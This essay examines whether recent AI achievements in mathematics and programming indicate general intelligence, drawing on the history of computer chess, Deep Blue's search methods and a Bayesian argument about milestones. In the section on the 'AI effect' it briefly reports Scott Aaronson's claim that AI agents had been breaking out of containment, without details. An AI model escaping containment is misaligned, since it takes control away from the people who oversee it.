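# The chess precedent in debates over whether recent AI milestones signal artificial general intelligence

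## Computer chess: what was expected of it and what it showed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, most of the intellectual tasks people can, though definitions differ on how many tasks and how well. Since late 2024, AI systems have reached notable human levels in olympiad mathematics, programming contests and a well-known set of abstraction puzzles. Researchers disagree about whether these results are evidence of general intelligence, and both sides cite chess. For decades, many of the people who thought hardest about the subject expected that a machine would have to be intelligent in some broad sense to beat the world champion. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a computer that could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

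### Why chess looked like a test of thought

The mathematician Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, drew up the first detailed plan for a chess program. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, conceded that the problem was "perhaps of no practical importance", but hoped that solving it would open the way to machines that could translate languages, make logical deductions or orchestrate a melody. Chess suited him as a starting point partly for technical reasons. Its moves and its goal are sharply defined, it is neither trivial nor hopeless, and its separate squares and pieces fit a digital computer. He also gave a philosophical reason. People generally believed that skilful play required thinking, so a good chess machine would force them either to admit that a machine could think or to narrow what they meant by the word. (Many later took the second way out,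 a habit with its own name, the AI effect.)

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958) that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. A year earlier, Simon had forecast that a computer would be world champion within a decade, but it took four decades. In *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story from February 1996 carried by The Spokesman-Review, Simon conceded that he had been wrong about the method as well as the date. He had expected computers to match people through selectivity, meaning a sense of where to look, and had not understood that brute force would do it.

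That concession shows that the whole expectation assumed a machine could play strong chess only the way people do. People who play chess well draw on memory, planning and analogy, which they also use in many other activities. Without that assumption, it doesn't follow that a strong chess machine must have those faculties.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter stated the expectation most boldly in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He wrote that some programs might be able to beat anyone at chess, but that they would be programs of general intelligence rather than mere chess programs, and one might well decline a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis returned to the passage after Deep Blue first played a match against Kasparov, in 1996. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he recalled finding the prediction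 far-fetched even in 1979, though he allowed that he might be remembering himself as more skeptical than he had been.

Hofstadter had changed his mind by then. Kasparov won the 1996 match but lost its opening game, and Hofstadter told the New York Times, in a story that The Spokesman-Review carried: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said a program could bypass deep thinking, the way an aircraft flies without flapping its wings. A decade of progress in computer chess had persuaded him, more than a year before Kasparov lost a match to a computer. He lowered his opinion of chess, ranking it below music and literature, but did not change his opinion of the machine.

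### How Deep Blue chose a move

In principle, a computer could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game, but Shannon showed why none will. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked a million lines a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A practical program therefore looks only a few moves ahead and estimates how good each resulting position is.

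The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a rule that turns a position into a number. Shannon's sample version counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. It subtracts half a point for each weak pawn (doubled, backward or isolated) and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. If White is a knight ahead but has two more weak pawns than Black and eight fewer legal moves, the score is 3 − 1 − 0.8, or 1.2 in White's favour. Deep Blue's function was far more elaborate, but it was also handmade. According to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, IBM built the function on the chess knowledge of grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

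A program that looks ahead has to assume that its opponent will also choose well. Shannon illustrated this with a position in which White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions. Since Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, each White move is worth only the lowest of its three scores. Those lowest scores are +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the first move.

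With a method called alpha-beta pruning, the program can choose the same move without scoring all nine positions. Suppose it has found that the first move is worth +1. It turns to the second move, and the first reply it scores is worth −7. The second move is now worth −7 at best, so the program can skip the other two replies. If the first reply to the third move also scores below +1, the program scores five positions instead of nine.

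The saving from alpha-beta pruning grows enormously with depth. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) gives chess an average of 35 moves per position, a little above Shannon's figure. At that average, a search of eight half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player) has 35⁸, or about 2.25 trillion, lines to score without pruning. The computer scientists Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore had shown that alpha-beta must score at least 2*w*^(*d*/2) − 1 lines, where *w* is the number of moves per position and *d* is an even number of half-moves. For this search, the minimum is 2 × 35⁴ − 1, or about 3 million. A machine scoring 200 million positions a second would take more than three hours without pruning and about a sixtieth of a second at the alpha-beta minimum.

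Nobody gets the ideal saving, because it requires trying the best move first at every turn, and finding the best move is the point of the search. Order matters a great deal. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois put the average cost under random ordering at roughly *w*^(3*d*/4), which for this example is 1.8 billion lines, some six hundred times the minimum. But good guesses are not hard to come by. A program can search to a shallow depth, note which moves looked best, and try those first when it searches deeper. When Plaat and colleagues measured three tournament programs, one each for chess, checkers and Othello, they found that in the more deeply searched positions where a cutoff occurred, the first move tried was enough to cause it more than 90 per cent of the time. They also cite reports that the chess programs Belle and Hitech came within factors of 2.2 and 1.5 of the minimum.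 (Their own argument is that the usual minimum is set too high, since a cleverer program could choose the cutoffs that are cheapest to establish.)

Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in their 1997 match, examined roughly 200 million positions a second. Kasparov (2017), in *There's No Shame in Losing to a Machine*, put his own rate at two or three positions a second. In three minutes, about the average time for a move in a tournament game, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions. By the same arithmetic, that is enough for a complete search of six half-moves without pruning, or twelve with ideal pruning.

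### What did not follow

Alpha-beta search also works for other board games, such as checkers and Othello, but for each one it needs a list of legal moves, a formula for scoring positions and a definite end to the game. IBM gave Deep Blue these only for chess, and a formula for scoring chess positions is no use for anything else. Deep Blue was a narrow system, one built for a single task or a small family of tasks. Even in chess, it could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality". As Davis pointed out, it could not have answered the question "What is checkmate?" or said whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

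In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, written in the week of Kasparov's defeat, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997) based his case against the machine solely on this narrowness. Deep Blue could win a game but could not discuss it or recognise a chess piece, and breadth seemed to him to be the essence of intelligence. He rejected the more popular complaint that the machine only searched "blindly". Any real explanation of intelligence, he argued, will build it out of small steps that are not themselves intelligent, and grandmasters have no idea what most of their own neurons are doing. He compared denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess to denying that an aeroplane flies because it does not flap its wings, a comparison Hofstadter had used the year before for the opposite purpose.

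Experts never settled whether Deep Blue had been thinking. Simon told the New York Times that it had, while the philosopher John Searle said in the same story that its skill at chess mattered no more than a pocket calculator's skill at addition. The disagreement matters less to the later debate about general intelligence than it might seem, because even if Deep Blue was thinking, it was thinking only about chess.

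People who had hoped to learn about the mind from computer chess were disappointed too. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" Hofstadter says in the 2013 profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. He complained that the victory gave no clue to how Kasparov sees a board. Davis judged Hofstadter's old prediction less harshly than Hofstadter himself did. He thought Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak, which is the ability that Hofstadter's book is about. Kasparov lost a year later despite that ability. Davis had written that a later program might well beat human abstraction inside a chess match, but that abstraction would still be worth far more everywhere else, a claim that a chess match cannot test.

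Deep Blue's narrowness may have come from its handmade scoring formula. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, had no human scoring rules. It played against itself, and reinforcement learning (training that adjusts a system toward whatever earns a reward) shaped a neural network to judge positions and suggest moves. According to DeepMind's *AlphaZero*, training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 for the Japanese game shogi and 13 days for Go. At chess, the trained program searched some 60,000 positions a second, against roughly 60 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional engine. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, reported that it still beat Stockfish by 574.5 points to 425.5. One learning method could therefore master three games with far less search, a kind of generality Deep Blue lacked. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each time the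 method needed exact rules to determine which moves were legal and a result at the end of the game to learn from, neither of which most human work provides.

### Performance and breadth

The chess episode is easier to describe with a definition of AGI that separates skill from range. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier accounts of AGI and found that they disagreed. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan's definition requires the ability to learn as broad a range of tasks as a person can. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI because they could handle almost any topic. Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, replied that range without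 reliability is not enough, and proposed a grid. Its rows measure performance against people who have the relevant skill. Its two columns separate "narrow" systems, which handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from "general" ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The blog Zbigatron reproduces the upper rows of the original version.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples (2023) |
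|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4, Virtuoso (later "Exceptional") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
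| 5, Superhuman | better than every person | Stockfish, AlphaFold | none |

In these terms, Hofstadter expected that only a general system could reach the superhuman level, but Stockfish, a narrow system that runs on any laptop, has reached it. The grid's placings of language models date from 2023 and are long out of date, but its logic does not depend on them. A general system earns a level only by performing at that level on *most* cognitive tasks, so one result cannot raise its rating, however high the score. That result can at most be evidence about how the system would do on the other tasks.

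Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the grid treats breadth as a choice between two categories, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they prefer five degrees of generality. AlphaZero illustrates their objection to the grid, in which Morris and colleagues put a system that mastered three games in the same column as one that mastered a single game. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use a different standard. Their 2025 definition, summarised in *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* (2026), requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the grid but finds that existing tests neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor compare machines with people robustly. Deep Blue falls short of AGI on all of these accounts, but they are less helpful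 for judging a system that does many things, some of them brilliantly.

Language models are such systems. They are neural networks trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and to reason in steps. Three of their results are mentioned most often alongside Deep Blue's. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. That September systems from the same two companies reached gold-medal standard at the world finals of the main programming contest for university students. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored about 76 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed so that stored skill would help little.

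Some people think these results show little about general intelligence, because experts said the same things about chess and a machine then met the test by a method nobody had counted as thinking. Others think they show a great deal, because the systems that won the medals belong to the same family as the ones that write essays and explain tax law, which was never true of chess engines. A third group accepts that the ability is real and wide but expects it to be limited to tasks such as proofs, programs and puzzles, whose answers can be tested, just as a chess game has a result. On this view, success on these tasks is much weaker evidence of ability in work where nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

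## The argument that chess warns against reading general intelligence into a milestone

People who cite chess as a warning argue that a machine doesn't necessarily have general intelligence just because it can do a task that people need general intelligence to do. Even if people do need it, a machine might do the task by a method that is good for little else, as Deep Blue did in chess.

Newell wrote that existing research had established that chess involves reasoning, search, and complex perception and memory. That research was on human players, so it did not show that a machine would need the same abilities to play chess. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) quotes the passage and replies, "Chess does indeed involve these abilities – in humans."

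The inference works fairly well for people, which is probably why it is so persuasive. Someone who is good at one thing is often good at similar things, so an examiner can use a few questions to judge how a candidate would do on many others. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AI systems don't follow this pattern. She adds that exams written for people rest on unstated assumptions, such as that the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. A bar exam result may therefore predict much less about a language model than about a law graduate.

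Hardly anyone who announces AGI explains the full reasoning behind the claim. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Without any of these, listeners have to judge the claim by what the model has done lately, and they will mostly have heard about its milestones.

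### The warning as a calculation

A little arithmetic shows how much a milestone can prove. Suppose that, before a test, there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is general, and that a general system would pass 90 per cent of the time. (These figures are made up, and only the pattern matters.) Write *n* for the chance that a narrow system would pass. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a system which has passed is general:

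(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × *n*) = 0.1 / (0.1 + *n*)

Imagine a thousand such systems, of which 100 are general, and suppose 90 of those pass. If *n* is 1 per cent, 9 of the 900 narrow systems also pass, so about 91 per cent of the systems that pass are general. If *n* is 50 per cent, 450 narrow systems pass, and the share falls to about 17 per cent.

The test and the general systems' performance are the same in both cases. Only *n*, the probability that a narrow system passes the test, differs, and people misjudged it for chess. Hofstadter's prediction in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* amounts to setting *n* at zero, in which case a win over the world champion would prove generality. Given enough hardware and a few decades of work, the true value turned out to be close to one.

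The relevant narrow systems are those that somebody built in the hope of passing the test, not unrelated software such as payroll programs. A famous test attracts able engineers for years, so *n* should usually be higher than the difficulty of the task suggests.

The 90 per cent figure may also be too high. People are the standard example of general intelligence, and most of them would fail these tests badly. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 72 of the 630 contestants won gold, and those 630 were already the best in their countries. Suppose a general system had only a 10 per cent chance of passing, against 50 per cent for a narrow one. Success would then lower the chance that the system is general from 10 per cent to about 2. This is already the case in chess, where anything that plays far better than the world champion is almost certainly a chess engine.

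### Why people misjudge the narrow route

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell offers an explanation of why people keep making this mistake. She lists four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts, and the second is the belief that what is hard for people must be hard for machines. DeepMind's researchers had described Go as among "the most challenging of domains", and Mitchell asks for whom it is challenging. She borrows a counterexample from the psychologist Gary Marcus, the party game charades, which children can play but which requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

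The roboticist Hans Moravec had given the reason decades earlier. Seeing and moving evolved over a very long time, and people do them so well that they don't notice the difficulty. Deliberate reasoning evolved recently, and people are poorly equipped for it. They find it hard and therefore admire it, but a machine may not need much to compete with them. On this account, the tasks people choose as milestones are likely to be the ones where they most underestimate *n*. Pure mathematics would rank high among these tasks, a conclusion Mitchell drew in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

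This pattern is only a shaky tendency, though. In 2021 Mitchell listed conversation among the hardest things for machines. Five years later she told the interviewer, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, that she "never would've dreamed" AI could get so far by training on human language and images. If conversation can go from hard to easy for machines in a few years, then we can't determine what a machine needs to do a task from how hard the task is for people.

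### Dreyfus and the first step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an older version of the warning when computers still played chess badly. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the first decade of AI research for the RAND Corporation and found that in one area after another, a striking early success was followed by optimism and then a stall. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had set off talk of machines holding their own against masters, but in its last official game, in October 1960, it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and one of the field's pioneers now thought the outlook for high-quality automatic translation "grim".

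The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had reported tangible progress, which they defined as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, a man who climbed a tree would be on his way to the moon. He later called this the first-step fallacy, a term that, according to Mitchell, he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Bar-Hillel had seen researchers in machine translation solve many problems quickly and feel that a working system was close. They did not realise that they had solved the simplest problems and that the few remaining ones were very hard.

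Dreyfus's objection differs from the one in the calculation, which concerns whether the machine that passed is general. He was asking whether its success brings anyone closer to a machine that is. Someone can consistently agree that Deep Blue was narrow and still think of it as a step on the way, and many people did. Mitchell found Deep Blue and then IBM's question-answering system Watson described as a "first step", and a very similar phrase used for OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The first fallacy she identifies is the assumption behind these descriptions, that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum.

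Dreyfus himself misjudged chess. He sorted intelligent activity into four areas and put chess, Go and the harder parts of mathematics in one where he expected digital computers to make only a little progress. He argued that a chess master first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board through a vague awareness of the whole position, and only then counts out the moves. A machine could count out moves but not zero in, so it would have far too many lines to examine. Thirty-two years later, Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by counting out moves. Dreyfus had described well how people play chess but mistaken that for what chess requires. Hofstadter, on the opposite side of the debate, made the same error.

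He also classed natural-language translation among the tasks he considered wholly beyond digital computers. In 2021 Mitchell listed it, along with chess and Go, among the things that had proved relatively easy for computers.

The argument still shows that a success doesn't count as progress toward general intelligence merely because it is a success. Dreyfus left open whether researchers were moving along a continuum or facing a break in it, like the man who climbs a tree to reach the moon. The answer depends on whether the method behind a success also works elsewhere, not on how impressive the success is. Deep Blue's method worked for board games and little more.

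### Mathematics as the next chess

Along with his 1957 forecast about the chess championship, Simon predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within the same ten years, in a passage Dreyfus quotes. The theorem forecast took even longer to come true than the chess one, and now that it has, comparisons with chess are common. Scientific American's podcast episode about research mathematics, *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026), opens with Deep Blue and Kasparov.

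DeepMind had already built most of a narrow route to success at the mathematical olympiad, so nobody has to argue from chess that one might exist. In 2024 it combined two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, and scored 28 points out of 42, the highest possible silver-medal score that year. People had to prepare the questions by hand, and the combined system exceeded the time limit. Still, if special-purpose software can score that high, *n* for the olympiad can't be small, and a medal alone is poor evidence of general intelligence.

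That argument is better than the analogy with chess, but it has the same limit. It shows that narrow methods can work, but not that the 2025 gold medallists used them. Similarly, the fact that a pocket calculator can do long division doesn't show that a child who does long division works the way a calculator does.

In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), Marcus and Ernest Davis gave another reason for caution about the gold medals, without mentioning chess. They called the results "awfully impressive" but pointed out that neither company had explained why its system did so much better than earlier ones. Without an explanation, they saw little reason to take it on faith that the unknown techniques would work on other kinds of problem. It was fair to put the burden of proof on those who claim the techniques are general, but secrecy about a method is not evidence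 that the method is narrow.

The astrophysicist Adam Frank names chess explicitly, and his version of the argument is probably the most widespread. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, Frank (2026) argues that the more than 300 mathematical results OpenAI had just released didn't herald superintelligence. He grants that they were an achievement, "full stop". But he says mathematics exists entirely inside the formal rules of logic, much as chess exists inside the rules for moving pieces, so it was always going to be open to machines that are good at applying formal rules step by step. The rest of science, he argues, deals with a messy physical world. Nobody can derive mountains or societies from axioms, and thought alone won't reveal what a new experiment will find.

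Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives a definition of proof that he credits to the mathematician David Hilbert. Under this definition, a proof is a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or a statement *B* that follows from two earlier statements, *A* and "*A* implies *B*". Anyone with enough patience, or a simple program, can use the definition to check a proof line by line, but it does not help with deciding which lines to write.

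Knowing the rules is not enough to play chess well, just as it is not enough to prove theorems. One could in principle find a proof by checking every possible sequence of statements, but that is as hopeless as following every line of a chess game to the end. Deep Blue avoided such an exhaustive search by pruning lines and scoring positions with a formula. A half-finished proof is harder to score because it has no obvious equivalent of being a knight ahead. Dreyfus had warned in 1965 that because chess and advanced mathematics can be written as formal systems, programmers wrongly assume that the thinking people do about them can be programmed too.

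The history of computer mathematics is also evidence against Frank's "always". Hilbert's definition is about a century old, and computers were proving simple theorems of logic by the 1950s. Yet in July 2025 Marcus and Davis wrote that AI systems had autonomously proved only one theorem of even middling importance, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996. They dismissed a forecast of world-class AI mathematicians within a year as "pure fantasy". Sixteen months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Mathematics had formal rules throughout this period, so something else must have changed, and the comparison with chess doesn't identify it.

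The second half of Frank's argument is that proofs are a poor sample of what scientists do, and that success with them is weak evidence of ability in the parts of science that begin in a laboratory. This doesn't depend on the first half, because it applies however machines became good at mathematics.

Two days after the Riemann announcement, Marcus wrote that the proof reminded him of Deep Blue's victory, "an absolutely amazing use of brute force in a special-purpose way", which hadn't generalised to much else. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, gives several reasons for the comparison. Alpöge had guided the work for months. The proof also relied on two tools that have no equivalent in medicine or business: Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and mathlib, a library of over two million lines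 of formal mathematics that people had spent years writing.

The point about checking is the strongest of these. A system that learns by trial and error needs to find out whether each attempt worked. This is clear at the end of a Go game or when Lean checks a proof, but it may take years to learn whether a business plan worked. The ability to check results is a more plausible common factor between chess and mathematics than formal rules are, because it affects how a machine could find good moves or proofs.

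The other grounds are weaker. Marcus argues that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed a human mathematician to guide the process. That may count against AGI under a demanding definition, but human mathematicians also need collaborators, and that doesn't make their intelligence narrow. He also quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anybody negotiate a contract. That would be just as true if a person had solved it unaided. The remark concerns the usefulness of the theorem, while the dispute about AGI concerns what else the system that helped to prove it can do. Applying Deep Blue's label of "brute force" to Claude also requires separate evidence, because although Lean can reject bad steps, something still had to propose the good ones.

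Mitchell is the most tentative of the three. In the Quanta Magazine interview, recorded that July, she asked whether machines outdoing people at pure mathematics would mean they were on their way to taking over everything, or whether it would be like 1997, when beating the best human chess player "did not necessarily mean that was gonna go anywhere in other fields". She leaned toward the second answer. She said that even physics is full of open-ended questions that nobody has formulated well and that no proof would settle. She also warned against treating a job as a list of tasks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, although AI systems beat doctors on tests of reading scans.

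But she had become less sure of the claim that the chess comparison mostly depends on. Speaking of a program that played an Atari game, she had told Strogatz in their earlier conversation that machines couldn't transfer their brilliance beyond the domain they had trained on. When he read the remark back to her, she replied that she no longer knew how to talk about transfer "when something's been trained on everything".

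### Weak evidence is not evidence of narrowness

Even in the calculation's discouraging case, where half of all narrow systems would pass the test, passing raises a system's chance of being general from 10 per cent to 17. Under the same assumptions, success would count against generality only if narrow systems passed more than 90 per cent of the time. It is therefore also a mistake to argue that because a narrow machine mastered chess, a machine that reaches a new milestone must be narrow too. The chess precedent is a reason to give the milestone less weight, but it does not show what the machine can actually do.

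One reply is that the warning applies less to some milestones than to others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for decades. Yudkowsky accepts that, with earlier results, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He considers the Riemann hypothesis different because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as the sign to watch for. This answers the concern about cherry-picking, but it doesn't rule out a narrow method, since Simon had named the chess championship forty years in advance and a narrow method was still enough to win it.

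Someone has to examine a system to find out which route it took. Mitchell's favourite illustration is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, and convinced many scientists. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then hid the questioner from the horse, and in another test had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know. Hans failed both tests. He had been reading tiny signals in people's faces that told him when to stop tapping. Mitchell describes a modern equivalent, an AI system that answered questions about scientific diagrams very well and still did so when researchers removed the diagrams.

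Nobody had to investigate Deep Blue in that way, because IBM's engineers had written its search and its scoring formula themselves. For the same reason, almost any starting estimate of the chance that it was general would have been too high. If the estimate had been one in a million, the win would have raised it to only about one in eleven thousand, even if just 1 per cent of narrow systems could have beaten Kasparov. Engineers didn't write language models' methods by hand, however, and one model may take on many unrelated tasks. The chess precedent can't show how high a starting estimate that record justifies, and people who reject the comparison begin their argument there.

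## The argument that language models are unlike chess machines

People who reject the comparison with chess make two arguments. The first is that Deep Blue could do only one thing, while a language model that wins an olympiad medal belongs to a family of systems that can do many. The second is that skeptics discount every achievement as soon as a machine manages it, and that chess is just the most famous example. Only the first argument offers evidence about the machines, since the second is about how people judge them.

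### One model for many tasks

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had built AI systems that played poker and the strategy game Diplomacy. When OpenAI announced its International Math Olympiad result in July 2025, he wrote that such results usually come from researchers who work for years on an AI that "masters one narrow domain and does little else". He gave Go, the video game Dota, poker and Diplomacy as examples. He said the olympiad model was a reasoning language model with some new general-purpose techniques. His colleague Alexander Wei wrote that OpenAI had reached this level "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but through advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Both statements are in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025).

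This contrast raises the starting estimate in the calculation from the previous section. For Deep Blue, that estimate was close to zero. Language models were writing essays, translating and fixing programs before any of them won a medal. The novelist Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, lists landmark systems from the Mark I Perceptron to AlphaGo and AlphaFold and points out that people trained each of them for a particular purpose. He adds that language models had a purpose too, but that training them at such a scale did something new.

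Suppose this record justifies a starting estimate of 50 per cent instead of 10. Even if half of all narrow systems would pass the test, success raises the chance that the system is general to 64 per cent, instead of 17. Most of that 64 per cent comes from the essays and translations, and the medal adds only 14 points. Because the medal shows ability in just one area, evidence of the system's range has to come from everything else it does.

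Skeptics objected at once that "general-purpose" might mean less than it seemed to. OpenAI had not disclosed its method, and a company can use a general method mostly on olympiad-style problems. AlphaZero is a clear precedent. It used one method to produce a separate network for each game, and Wei's statement about methodology would have been nearly as true of it.

Brown's claim is stronger because it is about the model as well as the method. He called the model "a general reasoning LLM" (large language model) in the announcement that Marginal Revolution reproduced. Still, a model that can discuss any topic may owe its skill at proofs to an enormous amount of practice on them. Neither Brown nor Wei said that this model had learned to write proofs without such practice.

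Human medallists also practise on old problems for years, and nobody calls them narrow for it. Practice doesn't make the skill less real, but it does weaken the prediction that the model will do equally well at work it hasn't practised. Outsiders couldn't test that prediction at the time, because the model was experimental and Wei said OpenAI wouldn't release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

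Brown also said the new techniques made language models much better at tasks that are hard to verify. An olympiad proof runs to pages and takes experts hours to grade, whereas each answer in AIME, an American mathematics contest, is a whole number from 0 to 999. If he was right, the training depended less than AlphaZero's on having a clear result to learn from. But a proof is still easier to verify than a business strategy, because experts nearly always agree in the end about whether a proof is correct, and a computer can check it once someone has translated it into a formal language.

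### The AI effect

People usually quote the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. In *CV*, a page on his website, Tesler wrote that what he had said, around 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The popular version turns his remark about human pride into a joke about a research field. Tesler explained that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they think is unique to it, so for them anything a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

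Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote that whenever somebody worked out how to make a computer do something, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". Chollet quotes her in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, along with Reed, who remarked that people would consider him highly bright if he beat the world chess champion.

Chess became the standard example because people had said so clearly beforehand what a win would mean. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, chess had stood in for thinking until Deep Blue won, and then "suddenly became less important in the intelligence discussion". The article credits Hofstadter with arguing that people redefine real intelligence whenever a machine meets the existing definition. He did this himself in 1996, when he decided that chess didn't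 require thought after all.

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists chess with arithmetic, memory and theorem proving as indicators of human intelligence that fell out of use once machines did better than people. The paper also recalls the hope that serious progress in chess would produce techniques useful for real-world problems, and adds "well, no". People therefore had at least two reasons to lose interest in chess, wounded pride and the lack of useful techniques.

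The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made an angry version of the complaint on 15 September 2026. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) appeared just after OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Aaronson recalled that twenty years earlier, he and his most skeptical colleagues would have seen no reason to panic until AI agents were breaking out of containment and AI was solving major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize problems. He wrote that both had now happened. He objected to what he called a "neverending shell game", in which people respond to each new feat by saying that nobody ever denied AI could do it, then name another feat that would really change their minds.

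Aaronson also proposed a test, which was to ask whether people twenty years ago would have seen the past few weeks' news as the start of a singularity, meaning runaway progress in AI. He thought the answer was yes, and that nobody should be allowed to take it back.

Aaronson's complaint is fair to anyone who named a condition, saw it met and then dropped it. It is less fair to skeptics as a group, because those who once named chess and those who now name contracts are usually different people, and neither group has dropped its own condition. Aaronson also relies on memory for what his colleagues would have said.

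More seriously, the time-travel test gives the wrong answer for chess. If news of Deep Blue's victory had reached 1977, plenty of well-informed people would have concluded that the machine had general intelligence. Hofstadter predicted as much in print in 1979. They would have been wrong, because the news didn't include how the machine had won. Aaronson's argument is stronger than theirs would have been, since he cites several very different feats instead of one. His claim is also about where AI is heading, so it could be true even if no present system meets a strict definition of AGI.

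### Telling a correction from an evasion

Chollet replies that McCorduck and Reed confuse a process with its product. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to acquire skills. In Deep Blue's case, the engineers had that ability and used it to make the program. He concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

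This makes the loss of interest in chess look much more reasonable. By 1997 people had learned that the chance of a narrow system passing the test, *n* in the calculation, was close to one. A test that narrow systems pass can't distinguish general systems from narrow ones, so keeping it for the sake of consistency would have been silly.

The chess precedent justifies dropping a test only when someone has shown that a narrow system can pass it. Deep Blue met this condition because people knew how it worked. A critic who drops a test merely because a machine has passed it is reasoning in a circle. The critic assumes that machines aren't intelligent and infers that whatever they do can't require intelligence, so no result could count against the assumption.

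The essay *Summits and Goalposts* (2026) uses an idea from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos to tell the two apart. Astronomers who believed that the Sun and planets circled the Earth kept adding epicycles, smaller circles on top of the main ones, to fit observations they already had, and the additions predicted nothing new. Later astronomers saw Uranus stray from the path that Newton's theory predicted. They proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and worked out where that planet had to be, and Johann Galle pointed his telescope there and found Neptune. Both groups were defending a theory against observations that didn't fit it, but the second group did so by making a new prediction that could have proved wrong.

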